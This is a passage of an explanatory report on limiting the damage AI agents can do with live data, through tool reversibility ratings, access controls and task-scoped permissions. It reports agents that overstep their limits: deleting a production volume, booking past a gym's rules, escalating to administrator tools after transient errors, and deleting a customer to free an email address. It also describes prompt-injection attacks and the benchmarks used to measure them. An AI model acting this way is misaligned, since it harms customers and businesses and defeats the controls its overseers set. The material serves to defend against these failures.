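They then compared the labels with MCP's hints for the 481 tools where this was possible, first converting each tool's hints to a class. Read-only tools became R0. Other tools became R4 if they were open-world, R3 if they were closed-world and destructive, and R1 if they were closed-world and not destructive. The two ratings differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class in 85 cases and the lower in 33.

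The overall agreement of 75% somewhat overstates how well the two ratings match on tools that can change data, because most of it comes from tools that only read. Among the 178 comparable tools that the registry places above R0, the two ratings agreed on 83 (47%). They could not agree on any R2 tool, because no combination of hints expresses compensation. For 20 tools, the hints would have allowed a call without the approval that the registry's class required. Ten of these were read-only according to their hints but irreversible according to the registry, a pattern one would expect from tools that send data to outsiders without changing any record.

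None of this shows that the registry is right and the hints are wrong, because the registry's labels are drafts, written and audited with AI assistance. The only review of them adds little independent support. Sufi, the second author, rated 148 of 150 tools and left the other two undecided for lack of evidence. For 139 of the tools, he approved in batches the ratings that an AI system had proposed. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (51%), were higher for 67 and lower for six.

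That 51% isn't an error rate for the registry, because the sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool. These classes made up a third of the sample but only 9% of the registry. Some of the AI's proposals were also wrong. For example, it rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option that writes a file. One author did the review and could see the AI's suggestions while reviewing, so the result can't show whether two people working separately would choose the same classes. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge this.

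Of the 31 tools that the registry labels R1, the review kept one in that class and moved the other 30 up. R1 would let an agent change data first and tell someone afterwards, so a mistaken R1 label matters a great deal. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. Until somebody runs a blinded study with several reviewers, a cautious owner should rate a tool R1 only after actually restoring data it has changed, rather than copying the label from a list.

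### Searching for a way back

A declared class gives a verdict on a tool but doesn't have to spell out the route back. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that looks for the route before each call. It uses a handwritten catalogue of which tools reverse or offset which others, together with a record of the current data that it rebuilds at every turn. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR searches for a sequence of inverse actions and gives each step a score from 0 to 1:

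- A step with an exact inverse scores *w*, a weight that expresses how confident the catalogue's author is in that entry.
- A step that is reversible only under a condition, such as a cancellation deadline, scores *w* if the condition holds now and 0 if it doesn't.
- A step that can only be compensated scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* stands for what remains after the compensation, such as a fee.
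- A step that uses something up for good, or has an effect outside the system, scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the retailer's engineers give address updates a weight of 0.95, and refunds a weight of 0.9 with a loss of 0.3. A refund then scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. An update followed by a refund also scores 0.63, so POLAR would refuse it, and adding an email would lower the score to 0.

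POLAR's advantage over a fixed class is that its answer can change with the data and its refusals come with reasons someone can inspect. But it also depends on human declarations, which describe pairs of tools instead of single ones. If the catalogue wrongly lists one tool as another's inverse, the search will find a route that doesn't work. Kang and colleagues call the sequence a hypothesis, not proof that recovery would succeed.

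They tested it with six models on a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Task scores improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the shop, the closest of the three to the running example, five of the six did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. These scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so they don't show whether the refusals were worth it. They suggest that reversibility alone is a poor test for customer service, because a customer who is owed a refund should get it even though the shop would struggle to take it back.

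### Rating the retailer's five tools

The ratings below assume that the retailer makes a nightly backup that only its database administrator can restore, and that the update tool saves the old value before writing the new one. "Reach" shows which records one call can affect, then which records a whole session can affect.

| Tool | What it changes | Reach | Who sees the result | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
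| Search customers | Nothing | Up to 10,000, read only | The agent and the company that runs the model | R0 |
| Update customer | Fields in one row | 1, then 10,000 | Staff and connected programs | R1, or R3 for the email address |
| Delete customer | One row and its links to orders | 1, then 10,000 | Staff and connected programs | R3 |
| Issue refund | One payment | 1, then every past order | The customer and the bank | R2 up to $50, R3 above |
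| Send email | A message in someone's inbox | 1, then every customer | The recipient | R4 for outsiders |

Three of the five classes depend on the inputs to the call. An update to a customer's delivery notes is R1, since the agent can write the old notes back. An update to the email address uses the same tool, but it is R3 because it changes access: customers reset their passwords through that address, so the call can give somebody else control of the account. An email to a customer is R4, but an email to a colleague in the warehouse might be R2, because a correction sent a minute later is usually enough.

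For refunds, the retailer has decided that it can write off a mistake of up to $50. Above that, an employee would have to contact the customer and ask for the money. Written as a rule, in the manner of Waghmare and Sufi's registry, this becomes:

```
tool:        issue_refund
base class:  R3
rule 1:      amount is a number from 0.01 to 50.00  ->  R2
otherwise:   keep the base class
```

The tool starts with the class of its broadest use, and a rule lowers that class only for calls that match a narrow form the engineers described in advance. If the amount is missing or is text instead of a number, the rule doesn't match and the call stays at R3. Assuming a call is harmless unless it contains something alarming would fail with a tool such as `execute_sql`, because a query can delete rows without containing the word `DELETE`.

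The search tool is rated R0, but a later email can disclose what a search returned. A company that rates each tool separately will miss this risk. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi raise the rating to R4 for any call that can send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on recorded runs.

### Why severity needs its own rating

Reversibility measures whether someone can repair a mistake, and severity measures how much harm the mistake does, including the harm before the repair. PocketOS's data came back within days, but by then its customers had spent a Saturday without their bookings. An email thanking a customer for her patience is R4 because nobody can unsend it, but a mistake in it would do little harm. If the retailer considered only reversibility, a person would have to approve every thank-you note. Considering only severity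 might lead it to treat a wrong refund and a leaked address the same way because they do about the same harm, even though it can correct only the refund.

Repeating a call can increase its severity without changing its R rating. A $50 refund is R2, and so is each of 600 such refunds, but together they come to $30,000. POLAR's score has the same limitation because it depends on the weakest step, so 600 identical steps score the same as one. The retailer should therefore estimate severity twice, for one wrong call and for the longest run of wrong calls that could happen before someone notices. One wrongly deleted customer is a nuisance that a phone call may fix, but in the example the agent deleted 30 in the six hours before staff noticed.

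Severity can be rated low, medium or high. Low could mean that a customer would hardly notice the mistake, medium that someone has to apologize or pay, and high that it could cost a person money they can't spare, expose private information or stop the business from working. Context matters more for severity than for reversibility, because the same call can be trivial for one record and serious for another. Deleting the record of a customer who registered years ago and never bought anything is R3 and low. Deleting the record of a customer with an order on its way is also R3, but more severe, because the shop may no longer be able to connect the parcel to her.

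## Which existing access and integration controls still work

Rating the delete tool R3 doesn't stop the agent from calling it. A separate control has to block the calls the agent shouldn't make, and most of the controls that can do this are older than language models. A call to `delete_customer` reaches the retailer's database as an ordinary command, and the database checks the account's permissions in the same way whether the command came from a model, a web form or an employee. If the account has no right to delete customers, the database returns an error and the row stays.

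### Checking every request where it takes effect

The system that holds the data should itself check every request, even if it approved the same caller a minute ago. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named this rule complete mediation in a 1975 paper on protecting information in computers. People who set up agents tend to break it by checking requests outside the system that holds the data, or by checking only once.

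A case from August 2026 may be an example of a check in the wrong place. Technology Decisions' *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. One plausible explanation is that the gym's booking page enforced the time limit but the server behind it didn't. A program that sends its own requests to the server could then book past the limit, though customers who use only the page would never notice the gap.

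The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In its invented scenario, a company adds an outside scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker who takes over the component can then use sensitive account functions, because the system relies on its earlier decisions, and go on to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. With complete mediation, the retailer's agent would lose its right to issue refunds as soon as an administrator withdrew it at ten o'clock, even in a session that began at nine.

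### The official position

In its January 2026 request for information on agents that make persistent external changes, NIST focused on risks that come from the model rather than those agents share with other software, such as flaws in login mechanisms. It still named two established ideas, least privilege and zero trust, among the measures already in use. Least privilege means that a program or person holds only the permissions its task needs. Zero trust means that a service doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the company's network. NIST also asked whether some established practices might be inappropriate for agents.

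NIST AI 800-5, the summary by Riggs and colleagues that found wide support for adapting established practice, also reports wide agreement that agents bring novel threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents asked the government for implementation guidance, among other things. Their support for established practice is the opinion of people who chose to respond, not a test of any control. It is still useful evidence because the request they were answering was about novel risks.

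Existing access controls probably need adapting largely because of agents' speed and the range of actions they can take. Companies often give employees more access than they need and rely on their slowness, judgment and fear of losing the job. Ordinary programs have none of these restraints, but they do only what someone coded. An agent works at a program's speed and can choose among actions almost as freely as an employee, so permissions that were safe for either may not be safe for an agent.

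The six agencies go further than NIST's respondents. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The retailer's agent handles personal data and money, so on a strict reading this advice rules out its current use.

### Anthropic's four layers

In its response to NIST, Anthropic divided an agent system into four layers:

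1. The model, with its underlying capability.
2. The tools it can call.
3. The harness, which is the natural place to record what happened.
4. The environment, which sets the outer limits, such as which files the agent can touch and which network addresses it can contact.

Anthropic argues that most security testing concentrates on the model, though the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure can do. A prompt injection that fools a model in a sealed environment with a few narrow tools does little harm, but the same injection could be disastrous if the model has access to a whole disk and a store of passwords. Since no model will resist every attack, Anthropic wants the hard limits in the environment, where they hold whatever the model does. A tight boundary can also give the agent more freedom inside it, because fewer of its actions need individual approval.

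The argument shifts much of the responsibility to Anthropic's customers, but it seems correct, at least for agents that can work in an isolated environment. A coding agent can work in a folder of copies, but the retailer's agent can't be isolated in this way because its job is to change live customer records. Of the environmental measures Anthropic recommends, limiting the agent's credentials is the most useful here, though the limits take effect only if the database and the payment service enforce them.

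### A separate identity for the agent

Companies often let an agent use an employee's login or an account shared with several other programs. If the agent deletes a record using an employee's login, the log shows the employee's name. Disabling a shared account to stop the agent may also take down other programs that use it, such as the company's website.

In the slides of its *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026), NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) warns that agents using human credentials cause a loss of non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if that person denies it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. It also recommends that companies keep a registry of agents, refuse any key that isn't in it, and regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running.

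A separate identity also makes it easier to stop an agent in an emergency. Unplugging one machine may not be enough, because an agent can reach many connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants identified revoking credentials as an area needing more attention.

NIST has not settled the details. NCCoE's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how organisations should issue and revoke its keys. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the plan is to adapt existing standards, so that someone can trace an action to the agent and then to the person who delegated the authority. The project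 has since released a summary of the comments it received and, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now reviews feedback on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term that US agencies have begun to use in place of AI.)

The other controls depend on the agent having a separate identity, because a service can't apply special limits to the agent's requests if it can't distinguish them from others. By itself, though, a separate identity wouldn't have prevented any of the 600 deletions at the retailer. The log would have attributed them to "support-agent".

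### OAuth scopes and short-lived tokens

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving a program limited access to a service without giving it anyone's password. With an agent, it works roughly like this:

1. The retailer's engineers register the agent with an authorization server, a program that issues tokens.
2. The harness requests a token with particular scopes, such as `customers.read` and `refunds.create`. A person or a company policy approves them.
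3. The authorization server issues an access token that expires after, for example, 15 minutes.
4. The harness attaches the token to each request.
5. The receiving service checks that the token is genuine, current and intended for that service, and that its scopes cover the operation.

The PocketOS token would have failed at step 5 if Railway had offered a scope for web domains alone and PocketOS had chosen it. Expiry would also have helped if the token had been in the file for longer than its lifetime. But a short lifetime doesn't limit the damage while the token is valid. The deletion took seconds, so even a one-minute token would have allowed it.

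Developers often request every scope at the start so that nobody has to approve more later. Many programs also hold a refresh token, which obtains new access tokens and may last for months. If an agent can read the file that contains both tokens, the access token's 15-minute limit provides very little protection.

Scopes also tend to be coarse. A scope such as `refunds.create` usually permits a refund of any size to any customer. Anthropic points out that an agent making payments may not need to pay arbitrary recipients, but says that protocol support for such fine distinctions is uneven, so the retailer will probably have to enforce such limits in its own services. Permissions computed for each task can be narrower still, but they require more infrastructure than standard OAuth.

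### Whose rights the agent uses

The retailer has to decide whether a call runs with the rights of the person who asked for it or with those of a service account, which belongs to a program. Service accounts are simpler and work when nobody is logged in, but they expose the retailer to the confused deputy problem.

Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, which held the computer's billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save some of its output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permissions.

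An agent with a service account is in much the same position. A customer can't open anyone else's order history on the retailer's website, but she can ask the agent to email it to her, and the agent's account can read every customer's orders. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an agent that installs security updates has broad write access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

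The standard remedy is to check both sets of rights, so that a call goes ahead only if the agent and the requester may each do it:

| | Customer C-4417 | The agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Her own | All | Her own |
| Fields it may change | All her contact details | Email, telephone, delivery notes | Email, telephone, delivery notes |
| Deletion | No | Yes | No |

This check works only if the service takes the customer's identity from her login. If the service takes it from a field that the model fills in, a sentence in a message can change the identity and bypass the check.

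The remedy also doesn't help when the requester has extensive rights. The manager who asked for the clean-up presumably had permission to delete customers, so the service would have allowed all 600 deletions. It also doesn't help if an agent reads the manager's email and follows an instruction that a stranger hid there, because the service still receives a request made on the manager's behalf, with the manager's rights.

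### Roles and attributes

Most companies assign permissions through role-based access control. An administrator defines a role such as "support staff", attaches permissions to it, and gives the role to everyone who does that job. Roles are easy to understand and review, and an agent whose role lacks the right to delete can't delete anything. Giving an agent the same role as its human colleagues, though tempting, also gives it every right the role has accumulated, which may include some that a few people use twice a year.

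Attribute-based access control adds facts about the particular request. At the retailer, the rules might look like this:

```
allow issue_refund     if amount <= 50.00 and order.paid = true
allow update_customer  if ticket.status = "open"
                       and ticket.customer_id = request.customer_id
```

These rules can distinguish between two calls to the same tool, as the ratings in the previous section require. For example, they can allow a $40 refund and block a $400 one. But if the agent can reopen a closed ticket or change the customer on it, it can easily undermine a rule by creating the condition that allows its own request. The rule should therefore use only facts that the agent can't edit.

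Both methods check one call at a time. BSA, a software industry group, told NIST that the way agents switch between tools makes "static policy enforcement" difficult, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A separate rule for each of the retailer's tools would allow a search and then an email that discloses the results.

### What the database can refuse

A database has its own accounts and permissions, and they still apply when every check in front of it has failed. In PostgreSQL, the retailer's administrator could create an account for everyday support with three commands:

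```sql
CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON customers TO support_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (email, phone, delivery_notes) ON customers TO support_agent;
```

The account can read the customer table and change three of its columns. It has no permission to delete rows, so a deletion fails with `permission denied for table customers`. This would have stopped the agent in the earlier log from deleting customer C-4471 to free an email address for C-4417. The most common mistake is to skip these commands and connect the agent with the account that owns the tables, which can do almost anything to them.

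Row-level security restricts which rows an account can see or change. The administrator could write a policy that shows the agent only the customer whose ticket is open. The agent then couldn't confuse C-4417 with C-4471, because its queries wouldn't find C-4471. PostgreSQL normally doesn't apply these policies to the table's owner, so connecting with the owner's account bypasses this control too. The control can also fail if the policy reads the customer's number from a session setting, where programs often store it, because an agent that can run its own SQL could change that setting. Row-level security also prevents some legitimate work. For example, an agent that can see only one customer at a time can't look for duplicates.

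Integrity constraints are rules about the data that apply to every account. A uniqueness constraint produced the "email already in use" error in the earlier log. A foreign key is a link that the database keeps valid, such as the one between an order and its customer. The administrator's definition of the key determines whether deleting a customer who has orders fails, leaves the orders without a customer, or deletes the orders too.

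The retailer's database evidently allows the deletion. The strict setting would have blocked the deletion of any of the 30 wrongly chosen customers who had an order on file. It would also have blocked the deletion of many real duplicates until someone moved their orders to the remaining record, but a proper clean-up requires that anyway. It would not have protected customers without orders.

### Checking the inputs

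Input validation means the receiving service checks the values in a request before acting on them. The schema in a tool's description covers only their basic form, but the service can also check that a refund isn't larger than the original payment, or that a delivery address is in a country the shop delivers to.

Check digits are an old remedy for errors like the transposed customer number in the first section. A check digit is an extra digit calculated from the others, as on payment cards. If the retailer's customer numbers had one, the service could reject C-4471 as a miscopied C-4417. A check digit wouldn't help if the model had confused two customers and copied the wrong customer's number correctly.

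Engineers often put validation where an agent can bypass it. For example, an MCP server may have careful checks, but an agent that can also run commands may contact the database or the payment service directly when the server rejects its request. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises advice that NIST and two other US agencies published in October 2026, mainly for organisations that train or test agents. The agencies advise these organisations to build controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It may therefore be worth closing gaps before deploying an agent, even those that no employee would have found by accident.

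### Limits on number and amount

Services have long limited how many requests a caller can make, mostly to stay online. The same limits can restrict how much data an agent with write access changes by mistake before somebody checks its work.

Suppose the retailer's customer service program accepts 50 deletions from the agent, then blocks more until an employee has reviewed them. In the clean-up, 30 of 600 deletions (5%) were wrong. At that rate, the expected number of wrong deletions before review is 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, instead of 30.

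Stopping the agent for review matters more than slowing it down. With a limit of 50 deletions an hour and no review, the agent would have made about 300 deletions in the six hours before staff noticed, and about 15 would have been wrong.

The figure of 2.5 is an average. If the agent went through the 600 records in random order, there would be about a 7% chance that the first 50 contained no mistakes, and even a perfect reviewer would then tell it to continue. A reviewer can also miss mistakes by checking too few records. If three of the 50 are wrong and she checks only ten of the 50, she has about an even chance of seeing none of the three. If every review missed the mistakes, the agent would finish in 12 batches and still delete 30 customers by mistake.

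Limits on amounts work similarly. A daily limit of $500 would stop the agent after ten refunds of $50. The retailer also needs a limit on the total refunded per order, because an agent that can't refund $180 at once might issue three refunds of $50 and one of $30, which might look like helpful problem-solving in the transcript.

The service should count everything the agent's identity does, across all tokens and sessions. If it counts deletions per token and the agent gets a new token every 15 minutes, the count resets each time. A count per session also resets if the harness starts a new session after an error. This is one more reason to give the agent its own identity.

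A limit on the number of calls does not prevent a single disastrous call, such as the one that deleted the PocketOS volume. Similarly, one database command can delete all 10,000 customer records, so a limit in the database should count affected rows rather than commands.

### Separate test and live environments

Companies often separate staging from production by name and habit more than by controls that would block a request. An agent in staging should have credentials that production doesn't accept, storage that production doesn't use, and no network route to the production database. If the agent is then wrong about which environment it is acting on, its command fails. This separation would have prevented the PocketOS deletion and probably the loss of the personal website in July 2026, where the agent had the live database's address and permission to empty it.

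Telling an agent that it is in a test environment doesn't isolate it from real systems. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* recalls how models attacked real organisations while Anthropic was testing them. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but the test machines were connected to the live internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's evaluation partner. A network allowlist, which blocks every address except approved ones, would have stopped the models from reaching those organisations. The US agencies' October advice includes strict allowlists that send traffic through a monitored gateway.

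Test systems can also have real effects. If engineers fill staging with a copy of the customer table and leave the email service connected, a trial clean-up will send notices to 600 customers. The retailer can try out its support agent in staging for a month, but the agent eventually has to work with live records, where separation no longer helps.

### Keeping secrets out of reach

To keep agents from finding tokens and misusing them, companies can store credentials in a secrets manager, a service that encrypts them and releases them only to approved programs. After the model writes a tool call, the harness or a separate program adds the credential to the request. The model never sees the credential, so it can't copy it into an email or use it with a different service.

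A secrets manager often fails to protect secrets from agents because the secrets leave it too early. A start-up script copies a secret into a file or an environment variable (a value that programs on the same machine can read), and an agent that can run commands can read it there. Sometimes the agent's own account is allowed to query the secrets manager, so the agent can retrieve any secret that account is entitled to. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns against keys that never change and keys that several agents share, because attackers can steal them and pose as a trusted agent.

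Secret storage limits the agent to the tools somebody gave it, but doesn't control how the agent uses them. The retailer's agent deleted 30 customer records without ever seeing a database password.

### Audit logs

An audit log records who did what and when. It doesn't block actions, but it can help staff discover a mistake sooner. An alert after the agent's twentieth deletion in an hour would have reached the retailer's staff long before six hours had passed.

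The receiving system's log is the most reliable. The harness's log shows what the agent requested, while the database's log shows what changed, including changes made through routes the harness doesn't cover. The TechRadar article, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, criticises the US agencies' October advice because its list of things to monitor (model, harness, host and network) omits the identities and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells help with such incidents, but the PocketOS case supports the criticism. The decisive evidence there would be Railway's record of which token was used for the request.

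A log entry should name the agent and the person it was acting for. The agent must not be able to change or delete entries, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends isolating agents where they cannot write to logs. The agency also notes that agents' logs grow very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find anything in them. Most companies would probably do better to start with alerts on a few operations, such as deletions and refunds, than to store all of the model's output, which may go unread.

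### What each control would have stopped

The table uses the incidents and the running example from the earlier sections. Its entries describe each control when it is configured properly and the other controls are absent.

| Control | A failure it would have stopped | A failure it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Confusion over whether the manager or the agent deleted the records | The deletions |
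| OAuth scopes | A token for web domains deleting PocketOS's volume | A wrong refund with a token for refunds |
| Short-lived tokens | Use of an old token left in a file | A deletion seconds after the token's issue |
| Checking the requester's rights too | A customer obtaining someone else's order history | The manager's ambiguous clean-up |
| Roles and attributes | A refund of $400 | Many wrong refunds of $50 each |
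| Database grants | Deleting C-4471 to free an email address | A wrong value in a column the agent may edit |
| Row-level security | Editing C-4471 while handling C-4417's ticket | A wrong address in C-4417's own row |
| Integrity constraints | Deleting the son's record while he has an order on file | Deleting it if he has none |
| Input validation | Two swapped digits in a customer number | A correctly copied number of the wrong customer |
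| Limits on number and amount | Most of the 30 wrong deletions, if the reviewer notices the first few | One command that destroys a whole database |
| Separate environments | An agent in staging deleting production data | A mistake by an agent that works in production |
| Secret storage | The PocketOS agent finding a token in an unrelated file | Misuse of a tool the agent was given |
| Audit logs | Six hours passing before anyone notices | Whatever happens before somebody reads them |

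PocketOS appears several times in the middle column because the agent did something well outside its task, which any of several ordinary controls could have blocked. The retailer's wrong deletions are harder to prevent. The agent was supposed to delete customers, it used the right tool and account, and most of its 30 wrong requests looked the same as the 570 correct ones. Only the foreign key and the limit on deletions would have made much difference. The foreign key protects only customers with orders, and the limit helps only if an employee recognises that a father and son are separate customers.

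## Narrowing an agent's authority to the task in hand

The retailer's support agent can delete customers because its role includes that right. When the manager asks for a clean-up, the database receives 600 commands like this one:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 'C-2085';
```

No one can tell from the command whether record C-2085 is a duplicate or belongs to the son of a man with the same name, and the agent is allowed to delete it in either case. A role lists everything the agent may do in any of its tasks, but the manager wanted one particular thing.

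Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, treat this gap as a design problem in access control. In their example, a company lets an agent read, export, create and delete records because different jobs need different rights. When a user asks only to see the latest records, the agent can still export and delete them. Zhu and Wang derive temporary permissions from each request, which can remove rights the agent already has but never add any. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, makes the related point that access control governs who can touch data, but not how an agent uses the data while it runs.

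An agent can have much more authority than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent asked to summarize the open issues in one GitHub repository. The agent needs two read-only tools, but a common type of token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access.

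### Where a permission can become narrower

The simplest change is to show the model fewer tools. For the clean-up, the harness could offer the customer search and delete tools but leave out refunds and email. This is stronger than telling the model not to use them. The server must still refuse calls to hidden tools, because a model can write the name of a tool that isn't on its list.

Permissions can also depend on which step of the task the agent has reached. Zhu and Wang consider a request very close to the manager's: "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve". They would issue one permission that allows only reading, and a second that allows deletion, but only after the user has picked a record.

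A permission can specify a call's arguments as well as its tool. If a user asks to delete record 123, a call to delete record 124 fails, even though it uses the right tool. If a user asks for a new entry with an amount of 23.50, the service refuses one for 2350.

For reads, the limits apply to the data returned. An agent looking for duplicates needs names and addresses, but probably not delivery notes or order histories, and it can't later disclose data it never received. Taking away the right to read doesn't remove data already in the conversation, so Parkinson and colleagues propose marking a session once the agent has read private data. The mark stays until the session ends and can block a later message to an outsider, even if the agent has given up its access.

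Some agents hand parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that runs from the user to the company operating the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and finally the tool. In a well-built system, authority shrinks as it passes along this chain. Limits on quantity need particular care. If the retailer's agent may delete 50 customers and starts three sub-agents with the same limit, together they can delete 150. Under Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, sub-agents draw on a single allowance shared with their parent. Nobody has yet tested the proposal in practice.

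### Whether agents choose the weaker tool themselves

Giving an agent every tool is simpler than restricting its access, but it relies on the model to choose the weakest tool that does the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested whether models do this. They built 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases, education and healthcare. Each had a task and six tools, three with ordinary rights and three with stronger ones, such as an administrator's override. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task by itself, so the agent never needed a stronger one.

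The researchers imitated everyday faults by making each ordinary tool return a temporary error on its first call and work on the second. The agent had up to five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Most of GPT-5.2's lapses followed an error. In 5 scenarios it went straight to a stronger tool, in 13 it tried one ordinary tool first, and in 35 it tried two.

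In one scenario, a small model had to enroll a student in a biology course. The enrollment tool returned a message to retry because the service was briefly unreachable. Instead, the model called an administrative tool that bypassed the enrollment checks. In the earlier log, the retailer's agent did something similar when it deleted one customer's record to free an email address for another.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues applied an existing method to two models. One model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. The other model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This isn't very surprising, since correcting a date or enrolling a student is a harmless request whichever tool the agent uses.

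Instructing agents to prefer weaker tools, and to retry before using a stronger one, reduced the problem. The instruction had less effect once the ordinary tools had failed, which is when agents most need it. Further training worked better. It started with examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning to reward models for finishing with ordinary tools and penalize them for turning to stronger ones too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and tool use changed little.

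The training and test scenarios had the same design, including the temporary errors, so the improvement may be smaller with real tools. A rate of 27% is also too high if the stronger tool can delete a database. Models will probably get better at this, and the best ones in the study already did fairly well, but a harness that doesn't offer the stronger tool avoids the problem with any model.

### ToolFence: from a request to a policy

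Someone has to turn each request into a policy, and a company can't have an employee do this for every customer message. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, give the job to a language model but keep it away from anything an attacker could have written. Suppose customer C-4417 is logged in and asks to change her email address. ToolFence would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a separate model call receives the customer's request and the schemas of the tools, taken from a list that the developers have reviewed. It sees no emails, web pages or tool results.
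2. This model writes one or more capabilities. A capability names a tool, the kind of effect it has, how often the agent may use it, and where each argument has to come from.
3. The agent works on the task as usual. When it proposes a tool call, an ordinary program called the monitor compares the call with the capabilities. No model takes part in this check.
4. If a capability covers the call, the monitor reserves one use and lets the call run. If the call has the right tool but a forbidden value, the monitor refuses it.
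5. If no capability covers the call, a second isolated model reviews the proposal. If it approves, the monitor adds a capability for this task, and the agent has to propose the call again.

For the address change, the capability might look like this:

```
tool:         update_customer
effect:       external write
customer_id:  C-4417                    (fixed by the login)
email:        new.address@example.com   (fixed by the request)
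uses:         1
```

Both arguments here have fixed values. Li and colleagues also allow derived and free arguments. A derived argument must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool called earlier in the same session. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay whoever is named on a bill, the recipient must come from that bill. A free argument, such as the wording of a note, can have any value because it carries no authority.

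Suppose the agent reads a message with a hidden instruction to change the address of customer C-4471 instead. The agent may follow the instruction and propose the call, but the monitor blocks it because the customer number is wrong. Text from a tool can supply a value where the policy allows one, but it can't create a capability.

The monitor also handles repeated calls. It deducts the reserved use if the call succeeds and makes it available again if the call verifiably didn't run. If the connection fails and it's unclear whether the call ran, the use stays reserved until that is known. This would prevent the double refund described earlier.

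Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with up to four models. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, attacks against Qwen3-max succeeded 21.2% of the time without protection and never with ToolFence. When not under attack, the agent completed 64.3% of tasks with ToolFence, down from 66.3% without it. In a subset of 200 cases, ToolFence increased the average time per task from 6.3 to 10.3 seconds.

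Checking arguments accounted for much of the protection. When the researchers removed this check on another benchmark, with a different model, successful attacks rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. A separate test included 285 proposed calls that the agent had no authority to make. A policy that checked only the tool would have allowed 254 of them, while the full set of checks allowed five. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the full set, because the researchers added many of the calls to test its checks on repeated use and on the stage of the task.

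ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several records that the agent reads during a long task. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 76.3% to 29.4%. All four benchmarks measure protection against attackers, so they provide only indirect evidence about mistakes made without an attacker, like the retailer's.

### Written policies and learned roles

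Developers can also write the policies themselves. Progent, a system Shi and colleagues published in 2025, lets developers express permissions as rules that software enforces. According to Parkinson and colleagues, Progent can narrow an agent's policy automatically but expands it only with approval. Written rules are easier to inspect than a model's output, but somebody has to foresee what each kind of task requires.

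Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, learn this from experiments. They run a task in a sandbox, an isolated test system that they can reset, then take a tool away and run the task again. The tool's necessity is the difference it makes to the chance of success:

*necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)*

One of Luo and colleagues' tasks was to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the file-reading tool cut the success rate from 0.93 to 0.05, so the tool's necessity was 0.88. The agents didn't need the command line, although those with full access used it in 31% of runs. When it was removed, they read a copy of the logs with another tool and still completed the task. A company that kept every tool its agents often use would have kept the command line, which can do far more damage than a tool that reads files.

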